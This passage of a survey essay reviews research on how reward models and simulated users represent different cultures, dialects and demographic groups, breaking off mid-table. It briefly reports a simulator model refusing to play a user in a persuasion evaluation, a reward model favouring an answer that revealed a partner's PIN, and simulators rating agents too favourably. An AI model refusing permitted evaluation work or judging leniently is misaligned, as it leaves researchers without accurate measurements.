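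*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of dataset can matter. It measures whether people prefer answers that agree with the user, taking the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracting the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment.

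Ties account for part of this, since the two answers were equally agreeable in 70 per cent of the Community Alignment pairs. But even with ties excluded, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent in the other two datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the difference to who is asked, which examples they see and what kind of judgment they have to make. A developer with only one of these datasets could easily mistake the effect of its design for a general fact about what people like.

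Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue in *PLURAL* that Community Alignment covers too few non-Western countries and mainly records preferences between generic answers, not the values behind them. When they trained a model on it, the model's answers moved moderately closer to a published profile of Indian culture but no closer to the Brazilian one. They instead used language models to turn answers from the Integrated Values Survey, which incorporates the World Values Survey, into about 500,000 artificial preferences covering 20 countries. In a blind comparison, Indian evaluators judged the answers of a model trained on these preferences more typical of their country's values than those of the Community Alignment model in 62 per cent of cases. Brazilian evaluators showed no clear difference (52 per cent).

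PLURAL assumes that people's survey answers predict which chatbot answers they would choose, but an answer typical of a country is not necessarily one its people prefer. The five-country survey gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because the dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate them when people chose everyday answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that their country-specific models kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' cultural profiles when trained with DPO, and 30 per cent when trained with supervised fine-tuning. Training can therefore remove much of the difference between countries even when the candidate responses include it.

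## What trained reward models favour

A reward model starts as a language model trained to predict text, and preference data only adjust it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama models with those built on Google's Gemma models to measure how much of the original model's leaning remains after this adjustment. The two groups of reward models favoured different values even when trained on the same human judgments.

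### One-word answers

The method builds on exhaustive token search, which several of the same researchers introduced in 2025. They ask "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", have the reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its fixed vocabulary as the answer, and rank the tokens by score. In the 2025 study, the top-scoring tokens were variants of "Love" for a Gemma-based reward model and variants of "Freedom" for a Llama-based one, although one developer had trained both on the same preference data.

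To measure this difference, Christian and colleagues used a psychological dictionary that sorts words under two broad concerns. Agency covers the pursuit of one's own goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion covers relationships with others (love, family, friendship). They had ten reward models score 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Six of the models were built on Llama and four on Gemma, and all ranked well on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

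When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when they were prompted for the worst thing, so the models were not simply giving high scores to familiar words. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, about the same as the gap in sharing between the two groups in the cooking game.

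Both model families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger in the Gemma-based models. These averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The results from a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, were less clear. As answers to what the best thing is, the Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that favoured the words as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing, so those three differences may have little to do with values.

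Model family also overlaps with size in this sample, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based models had more than 8 billion. The researchers needed further experiments to show that the base model was responsible.

### Back to the base models

Christian and colleagues first tested the language models themselves, measuring how likely small versions of Llama and Gemma were to answer the question with each of 82 nouns. Llama favoured words related to agency, and Gemma favoured words related to communion. This was true of both the versions tuned to follow instructions and the versions trained only to predict text, so the difference existed before any annotator compared two answers.

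The researchers then treated the difference between the two language models as if it were a reward. When a developer trains a chatbot on a reward, with the usual penalty for straying too far from the original model, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

This is the noisy-rational formula, with the original model's output probabilities as the starting point and β setting how strongly training follows the reward. The formula can also be inverted to find the reward that would turn any language model into any other. That reward is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, up to a constant and a choice of scale.

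Very unlikely tokens distort this calculation. Suppose one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, compared with only 1.4 for a sensible answer whose probability rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the sensible answer's score to 0.35 and the meaningless token's to almost zero.

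By this measure, "Freedom" was the token, out of about 85,500 tokens, that the small Llama model favoured most over the small Gemma model. "Love" ranked second to last, above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally widened as the models grew.

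### How much preference data it takes

In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that more data reduced the gap. They estimate that overcoming it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Small cultural groups rarely supply that many, so a reward model trained only on their judgments would probably keep more of its base model's leaning.

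A reward model based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one. It still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 comparisons, the largest amount of data used. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, and may also have preserved its leaning.

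A narrow range of candidate responses could help explain why the leaning lasts, since annotators may rarely have to choose between an answer that stresses independence and one that stresses relationships. The training method may matter too. Christian and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and retraining the whole model might remove more of the leaning.

### A resemblance to cultural psychology

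Agency and communion resemble independence and interdependence, which cultural psychologists use to compare societies. They also resemble the disjoint and conjoint models that Savani and colleagues used to explain choices in California and Mumbai. But Christian and colleagues did not measure them as cultural values. They took their dictionary from research on personality and on how people perceive one another, used English questions, and did not put those questions to people.

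Three model families are too few to show whether Qwen's preference for communion reflects its Chinese origin. Gemma, which is American, also leans towards communion when compared with Llama.

The leaning that a preference learner inherits from its base model acts like a prior belief about what people value. It affects the reward, R, but not the assumption about how rewards produce choices. The base model therefore supplies some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann argued cannot come from behaviour. A developer who picks a base model for its test scores adopts these assumptions without considering them.

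### Disagreement, dialect and ignorance

Other researchers have audited reward models group by group. Their audits measure different things, though people often describe all the results as bias. If a user asks what to write in a wedding card, for example, a reward model might score a short message higher even though most people in the user's community would prefer a long one. It might score a message lower because the message uses the community's dialect, or it might not encode the fact that a certain phrase is considered unlucky there.

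Only the disagreement about length bears directly on the human model, because it compares the reward model's scores with preferences that people expressed. The dialect problem concerns how the reward model processes text, and the problem with the unlucky phrase comes from a missing fact. Both problems could occur even if the human model described perfectly how people's preferences produce their choices.

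### Opinions in the scores

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined whose opinions seven openly available reward models share. Elle had each model score every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys, then turned the scores into percentages using the noisy-rational formula with β set to 1. Elle compared these percentages with groups' actual answers, where a match of 1 means the two are equal. Elle also compared the models with the participants in PRISM.

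The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group did. In PRISM, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the models tended to rank the American groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They agreed most about income groups (0.91) and much less about education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). The closest matches were with people from the American South who had less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views matched poorly.

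This seems to conflict with the finding of Santurkar and colleagues that OpenAI's tuned models were closest to highly educated Americans. The conversion into percentages may partly explain the difference. Suppose a reward model gives almost the same score to all four answers on a scale, so that each gets 25 per cent. Under Elle's measure, a group whose answers split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent would have a match of 0.83, and a group that split 70, 20, 10 and 0 would have a match of 0.63. The first group would look better represented even though the model favours none of the answers. People with strong political views tend to give lopsided answers, so they would rank low when a model's scores are nearly equal.

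The size of the scores is also partly arbitrary. Dividing them all by ten would make the percentages more even without changing which answer scores highest. Inference from human choices has the same ambiguity between β and the size of rewards. Comparing the results with those of an imaginary model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the ranking of groups comes from converting scores to percentages.

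Elle then tried three ways of steering the reward models towards particular groups: adding a short self-description to the prompt, telling the model to answer as a member of the group, and inserting a survey question about the person's background with its answer. None reliably helped. The effects were tiny (standardised sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the groups better without steering. One likely reason is that preference datasets seldom include information about who made each judgment, so reward models have had little chance to learn how a person's background should change a score. Most of Elle's data date from the third quarter of 2024, and newer models may respond better to steering.

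### Agreement with people's choices

Survey answers are only indirect evidence of which chatbot answers people prefer. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used the PRISM ratings directly. For every pair of answers that a participant had rated, they checked whether each of nine reward models preferred the same answer as the participant. They divided participants by nine characteristics. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the agreement rates of the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

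| Characteristic | Smallest and largest gap among the nine models | Average gap | Models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 11.6 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 5.9 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 5.8 | 9 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 2.5 | 4 |

The gaps exaggerate the differences between typical groups because each compares the two extremes. If a small religious group supplied only 100 comparisons, its agreement rate would have a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily land at one extreme by chance. The significance tests allow for group size, but they treat comparisons as independent even when they come from the same participant, and each participant supplied many. The evidence for location and ethnicity is stronger than for most other characteristics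 because the differences appear in nearly every model.

Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven distribution of annotators around the world causes some of the gaps. They also found that two reward models with the same base model but different preference data had markedly different gaps, so the base model is not the only influence on which groups a reward model agrees with.

A reward model can agree less often with one group's choices without being wrong about what that group prefers. Suppose two groups each prefer the better answer by one unit, and a reward model picks the better answer every time. If the first group has a β of 1 and the second a β of 0.75, the model agrees with 73 per cent of the first group's choices and 68 per cent of the second's. This 5-point difference is close to the average gap for ethnicity, even though the model is right about both groups' preferences.

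How people use a rating slider could have the same effect. Li and colleagues counted even a one-point difference between two ratings as a preference, so someone who rates most answers similarly will produce many accidental preferences that no reward model could predict.

Researchers could ask participants to rate some answers twice to see whether a group rates inconsistently or disagrees with the reward model. If its members repeat their own ratings as often as members of other groups do but agree with the model less often, the model has probably learned preferences that differ from theirs. Without this check, a developer who retrains the model to equalise agreement across groups might be fitting noise.

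### A penalty for dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They translated prompts and answers from RewardBench, which are mostly in what they call White Mainstream English, into AAL using rules that AAL speakers had checked. Some rules change the grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and others change the spelling to reflect pronunciation. If the translation preserves the meaning, the better of two answers should remain better.

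All 17 reward models identified the better answer less often after the exchanges were translated from mainstream English into African American Language (AAL). Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one exchange, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model preferred the refusal in the mainstream English version, but preferred an answer that gave a PIN in the AAL version.

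The models also scored the AAL versions of answers lower, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. This happened even when the user's prompt was in AAL. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to reply in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

Results for text written by people were mixed. Mire and colleagues used social media posts and other texts in AAL, each paired with a person's translation into mainstream English. Nine reward models scored the AAL versions significantly higher, six scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the penalty on the translated RewardBench text may therefore come from awkward spellings produced by the translation rules. But these texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot answers, so they are not an ideal test either.

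Newer research also suggests that the penalty depends on context. In a 2026 study that followed dialect through each stage of a language model's development, Elle found that reward models scored isolated words found only in AAL higher than those found only in standard American English. In full passages of reasoning, they penalised dialect by amounts that varied with the task and the model. This is a reason for caution about one-word tests, including the comparison of "Love" and "Freedom", though Christian and colleagues report that earlier searches with answers of up to nine tokens gave similar patterns.

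It isn't obvious what a reward model should do when a user writes in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Speakers may differ in whether they want a reply in standard English. The translated data don't show which reply they prefer, because the researchers kept the original judgments about which answer was better and did not ask AAL speakers to choose.

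### The same answer for a different person

A reward model can also score the same answer differently when the prompt describes a different person. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male. They used requests for which this should not matter, such as cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers kept only the answers that contained no racial or gendered words, and had a widely used type of reward model from the company Skywork score each one under both prompts.

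| Prompts compared | Average advantage of the first prompt | Comparisons in which the first prompt scored higher | Advantage for answers written for the first prompt | Advantage for answers written for the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0.243 | 69.0% | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male and female | 0.236 | 73.8% | 0.379 | 0.088 |

Identical answers scored higher when the prompt named a white or male person. If two answers to the same prompt differed by 0.24 in score, the reward model would predict that people choose the higher-scoring one 56 per cent of the time.

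However, this general advantage does not affect the usual form of training, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Adding 0.24 to all their scores leaves their order unchanged. The advantage could still mislead a developer who compared raw scores between users, for example to check whether everyone was getting equally good answers.

The last two columns of the table show the part that does affect training. An answer's score gained more from the white prompt if the language model had written the answer for that prompt, and the same pattern held for gender. The bonus for matching the answer to the person, calculated as half the difference between the columns, is about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Training on these scores encourages a chatbot to vary its advice by race or gender when these are irrelevant.

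Demir and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning increased such differences. Their best remedy swaps the demographic words in an answer and compares both sets of answers under the same prompt, so any general advantage cancels out. It slowed the growth of the differences but did not prevent it. The identical-answer test covers one reward model and two contrasts that matter in the United States, so it cannot show how reward models treat people from different countries.

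### A test of cultural knowledge

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark, or CARB. It has 8,576 questions about ten cultures, each with its own language: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. The questions cover common knowledge, values, safety and figures of speech. They come from sources such as a cultural encyclopaedia, the World Values Survey, collections of toxic prompts and lists of idioms.

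For each question, a reward model has to pick the one appropriate answer out of four. The researchers created the appropriate answers by giving strong language models a reference text about the right culture, and the others by giving models references that did not match. Three people checked 200 sets of answers for each culture and agreed more than 80 per cent of the time.

The test covers both classifier reward models, which give each answer a number as in the standard method, and generative ones, which write out a judgment. The table shows a few of the leading results as percentages of correct choices. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

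| Reward model | Type | German | Thai | English | Arabic | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Generative | 83.4 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 85.3 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 78.1 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |

Comparing the columns doesn't show which cultures the models understand best, because the questions differ between cultures and some sets are probably harder. Both generative models scored lower in English than in Thai, although language models generally learn from far more English. Comparisons between models in the same language are more reliable. Across the benchmark, models did best on safety and worst on values.

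Reward models might also sometimes pick the appropriate answer because it is better written. Only strong language models wrote the appropriate answers, but all 24 models in the study, including weaker ones, could supply the inappropriate ones.

A reward model's CARB score helps predict how well a chatbot trained with it will answer cultural questions. The researchers trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models and tested each version on other sets of cultural questions. Differences in CARB scores accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the chatbots' performance, compared with less than 10 per cent for scores on a general test translated into many languages. A developer choosing a reward model for several countries would learn more from CARB than from the translated test.

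### Labels and concepts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested what the scores depend on by altering the answers to 100 questions about common knowledge in each of three cultures. In one version they changed the central cultural fact but kept the culture's name, which should lower the score. In the others they removed that name, changed the language of the answer, or rephrased it, none of which should change the score much.

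The best of the five classifiers and the best two of the five generative models reacted more to the false fact than to the superficial changes, as they should. The other seven did the opposite, so reliance on surface features is mainly a problem of the lower-scoring models. The researchers' standard is debatable in one respect, since it is reasonable for a reward model to mark down an answer in a language the user did not write in.

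Their remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a generative reward model, before judging, to write criteria for what would make an answer appropriate in the culture. The model receives a point for a correct judgment and loses one for a wrong one. It receives a further reward if the criteria make the correct judgment more probable than it would be without them.

Training with the new method raised a small Qwen model's score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions from 62.6 to 78.8 per cent. Most of that gain seems to come from the training data. When the researchers retrained a rival method with a comparable set-up, it reached 75.5 per cent, so the new method itself added about 3 points.

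A perfect score on CARB would not show that a reward model has the right human model. The correct answers come from reference texts, and a Korean user may not want the answer that best fits Korean custom. Knowledge of customs could still help a system interpret choices, such as a guest's refusal of the last piece of food, but CARB tests how well reward models judge answers, not whether they can explain why someone chose one.

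### How far to trust measures of cultural alignment

Many studies of cultural alignment compare a model's answers to survey questions with those of people in different countries. Christian and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how stable models' preferences are. They cite a 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, *Randomness, Not Representation: The Unreliability of Evaluating Cultural Alignment in LLMs*.

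Elle cites Röttger and colleagues, who similarly criticise survey tests. Chatbots may refuse to answer a survey question or give an invalid answer, and small changes in prompt format can change their choices. Scoring every answer with a reward model avoids refusals and invalid answers, but wording may still affect the scores, and Elle's main experiments used only one question format.

Multiple-choice results may also fail to carry over to ordinary conversation. One remedy that Demir and colleagues tried did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests of bias but much worse when the chatbot wrote full answers. The chatbot's replies to two groups often began the same way and then diverged. A survey would miss this because it records only a single choice.

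The survey questions may be a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot. CARB takes its questions about values from the World Values Survey. That survey's main dimensions did not distinguish the five countries when people chose answers to everyday requests, so a reward model could do well on CARB's questions and still predict such choices badly.

A more reliable test would ask each question in several formats and report how much the results vary. If a model's match is 0.80 with Japan and 0.77 with Mexico, but rewording the questions moves both by 0.05, the difference between the countries means little. Researchers could also split each country's respondents at random and measure how well one half matches the other. This would show the best score a model could reasonably achieve for that country, which may be lower where people disagree more.

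## Simulated users in place of people

A reward model stands in for the people who judge answers. Developers also need someone to talk to an agent, a chatbot that can take actions such as changing an order, when they test or train it. Increasingly, a second language model plays this user. The simulated user is itself a human model, since it receives a goal and writes the messages a person with that goal might write. But it has no β or discount rate that an engineer could inspect.

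### How a simulated conversation becomes a score

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated user gets private instructions. In one retail task, it is told to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, or only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. The agent has to get the details of the request from the user, look up the order and follow the shop's policies. A program then checks whether the shop's database ends in the correct state and whether the agent gave the user all the required information, so the agent fails if the simulated user never mentions the thermostat.

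Simulated users can also supply the rewards used in training. *UserRL* (2025) provides eight environments for training agents by reinforcement learning on simulated users' feedback and rewards. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares training an assistant on the simulated user's own reward with training it on an external judge's. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that reward designs have grown from a single signal of task success to dedicated reward models, as simulated users have become vaguer, more emotional and more individual.

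A simulator's quirks can affect an agent's score. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in a persuasion task, and the agents it was supposed to test received zeros unrelated to their ability.

### Shoppers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated user with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran the retail tasks five times with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both agent and user, then picked three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0 to 100 per cent. Each participant attempted four of these 18 tasks in English with the same agent. The American participants identified as White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American English. Most groups had about 40 people.

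The instructions gave every participant a goal. If participants took their goals equally seriously, differences in success reflect how they pursued those goals and how the agent responded. Few of the other comparisons between populations hold the goal fixed.

To measure how well simulated users predict results with real ones, the researchers compared the agent's success rates at each difficulty level:

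calibration error = sum of [share of conversations at that level × |success with people − success with simulated users|]

Suppose an agent succeeds on 20 per cent of hard tasks and 80 per cent of easy tasks with simulated users, but on 40 per cent and 60 per cent with people. If there are as many hard tasks as easy ones, the average success rate is 50 per cent with both simulated users and people, but the calibration error is 20 points.

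| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| United States, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

With simulated users, the average success rate on these tasks was 50 per cent by design. The average for India is close to that because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others, but the calibration error for India is as large as for speakers of African American English.

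The gap between the two American dialects is 8.2 points. The largest gap between countries is 5.7 points, even when only Standard American English speakers represent the United States, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. An engineer who built one simulator per country would miss a difference within the United States at least as large as any between countries.

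With about 160 conversations per group, chance could produce the 8-point dialect gap among young people. The evidence is stronger across all ages. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of Standard American English speakers' tasks and 39.4 per cent of African American English speakers' tasks, and the difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55 the gap was 19 points, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American English.

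The cause is unclear. Some reward models penalise text in African American English, but Seshadri and colleagues did not test whether participants' wording caused the failures, and dialect coincides with race in their samples. One clue is that the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an order for the wrong item, in 37 per cent of conversations with young speakers of African American English, compared with 28 per cent of those with young speakers of Standard American English.

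The calibration errors probably overstate how badly the simulator fits every group. An agent that completes a task in 20 per cent of attempts has a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0 per cent" tasks were not impossible. People would then seem to do better than the simulator predicted, even if it imitated them perfectly. This problem affects all the groups, so the comparisons between them are more reliable than the size of any one error. Still, the errors come without margins of uncertainty, so differences of two or three points may mean little.

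Seshadri and colleagues also tried to make the simulated users more local by giving them a typical name and a home city. This reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants (Mumbai), increased it by 8.6 for Kenyans (Nairobi), and made almost no difference for Nigerians (Lagos). Telling the simulator to use fewer polite phrases helped for Indians and Kenyans but not for Nigerians. Some of these changes could be noise, since 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level when the researchers reran the simulation with the less polite user.

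The choice of simulator affects results about as much as dialect does. The same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### More cooperative and more easily pleased

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. Three people attempted each task, and the agent was always GPT-5.2.

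The simulators were more cooperative than people. About 29 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite words in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. When the agent asked one participant for a name and postcode, the participant gave only those. GPT-4o, given the same task, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it could not remember the order number. When the agent looked up the wrong flight, a participant bluntly repeated that the flight was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

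Replacing people with simulated users made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Four models specially trained to imitate people instead made the agent look worse, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following the task instructions.

Simulators also tended to rate the agent more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 18 per cent of the scale for overall performance and 55 per cent for resemblance to a human, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. τ-bench's automatic check did not reliably match people's opinions either. People considered the agent successful in 71 per cent of the conversations that the check marked as failures. The success rates for the four countries rely on the same kind of check, so they may not show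 how satisfied those participants were.

Zhou and colleagues did not test cultural differences. All their participants lived in the United States, and 89 per cent said English was their main language. The researchers also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which people seemed to play their role badly. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, six of which a researcher considered acceptable. If GPT-5 rejected unusual styles more often, the remaining sample would be less varied.

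More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. On an overall index of resemblance to people, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Prompting did not easily close this gap. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

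### Expecting people to be rational

A simulator also needs to predict people's decisions. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested 2024 models on choices between gambles. Suppose somebody can have $45 for certain or an even chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a person who maximises expected value would take it, but many people prefer the $45.

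The study tested how well models could predict people's choices in 9,831 problems from an existing dataset. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Part of this gap arises because each prediction was a single choice while the human data were percentages, but the pattern was similar when the models predicted percentages. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's choices than its predictions for people were.

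Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse step, inferring preferences from choices, which reward inference depends on. The models saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and both were close to the ranking implied by the noisy-rational formula. People, too, tend to interpret others as more rational than they are. A simulated user could therefore seem realistic to human reviewers while making choices that real people would not.

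Newer models that reason before answering seem at least as close to the rational ideal in their own choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans on gambles. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect maximiser of expected value, while no leading model had a correlation above 0.42 with people. The study used only three pairs of gambles, chosen to resemble classic problems on which people depart from expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. Both results concern the models' own choices, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models would portray a user.

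*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what players expect of others. In one of its games, 18 players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to half the average wins. The more steps of reasoning a player expects from the others, the lower the best choice. Students in the original experiment picked 27 on average, while the averages for five models told they were playing against students ranged from 2 to 20.

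### Simulated gamblers in four cities

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tested whether models could reproduce the choices of people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, each participant's city, age, gender, education and income, then asked for that person's choices between lotteries. From the answers they estimated a risk-aversion parameter, r, using the formula

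U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where U(x) is the value a person attaches to a payment of x. Someone with an r of 0 cares only about the average payment, and a higher r means more caution.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

One Sydney lottery offered an equal chance of winning 20 or 0.5. Someone with the real participants' average risk aversion (r) would accept as little as 7.3 for certain instead. The equivalent amount is 1.7 for the participants simulated with GPT-4o and 5.6 for those simulated with o1-mini.

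GPT-4o therefore simulated people in every city as too cautious rather than too rational. In the earlier study, where it maximised almost perfectly, it had written out its reasoning, whereas Song and colleagues asked only for the choice. Liu and colleagues had also found that GPT-4o's predictions followed expected value much less closely without written reasoning. Whether a simulated user is too rational or too cautious may thus depend on the prompt.

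Song and colleagues conclude that the models apply much the same attitude to risk everywhere. GPT-4o put the four cities in the right order, but this is weak evidence of cultural knowledge, because the lotteries and samples differed between surveys. Dhaka's sample consisted entirely of male taxi drivers, and Sydney's had only 64 people. Writing the prompts in Chinese made the simulations less accurate for Hong Kong and Nanjing. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's r rose from 0.36 to 0.95, much further from the true value of 0.13.

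A broader test gave similar results. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) had 45 models predict how groups of people would answer questions from 20 datasets covering more than 130 countries. A score of 0 means doing no better than assuming every answer is equally popular, and 100 means a perfect prediction. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and more reasoning did not help. Tuning models to follow instructions improved predictions where most people agreed but worsened them where people disagreed. Models had the most trouble with groups defined by religion or ideology.

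These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models have become better at predicting human behaviour, and suggests training them on targeted human data. However, the models it tested weighed the features of a choice differently from people.

### What training on simulated users might change

Training with simulated users improves agents at some tasks. *MIMESIS* reports that, with GPT-5.6 playing the user, an agent trained with the UserRL method scored 26.9 on average, compared with 19.4 for the untrained agent. *UserRL* reports that the method's gains also carried over to real users in some evaluations.

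An agent could nevertheless learn habits that work better with the simulator than with some groups of people. Suppose a hasty approach to requests works 90 per cent of the time with users who give all the details at once and 40 per cent of the time with users who don't, while a patient approach works 75 per cent of the time with both. If 90 per cent of simulated users give all the details at once, the hasty approach succeeds in 85 per cent of conversations, and training favours it. In a community where only 40 per cent of people give all the details at once, it succeeds in 60 per cent, and the patient approach would do better by 15 percentage points.

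That would make the agent less useful to the community without necessarily changing the values in its answers, such as the weight given to family or tradition. These studies show that simulated users fit some groups worse than others, but none compared an agent's values before and after training on simulated users, so they don't show that such training shifts those values towards one culture. To find out, researchers could train copies of one agent with simulators fitted to conversations from different countries, then have people in each country use all the copies without knowing which was which.

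## Whether a choice against one's own liking is a mistake

Some of the students in Mumbai liked one pen best but took another, perhaps out of regard for what others expected. A preference learner can treat such a choice as an error to correct, a constraint to respect, or part of what the student values. An engineer would have to decide among these even if they knew exactly how often people choose against their own liking.

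### Three rewards from the same choices

Suppose a student chooses pen A over pen B 80 per cent of the time when alone, but 40 per cent of the time with friends who expect people to leave A for somebody else. With β at 1, the private choices imply a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in favour of A. The choices in company imply a gap of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so the friends' presence shifts the inferred gap by about 1.8.

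| Reading | How the learner explains the shift | Reward gap with friends present | What an assistant would choose for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Social pressure distorts the choice by 1.8 units | 1.39 in favour of A | A |
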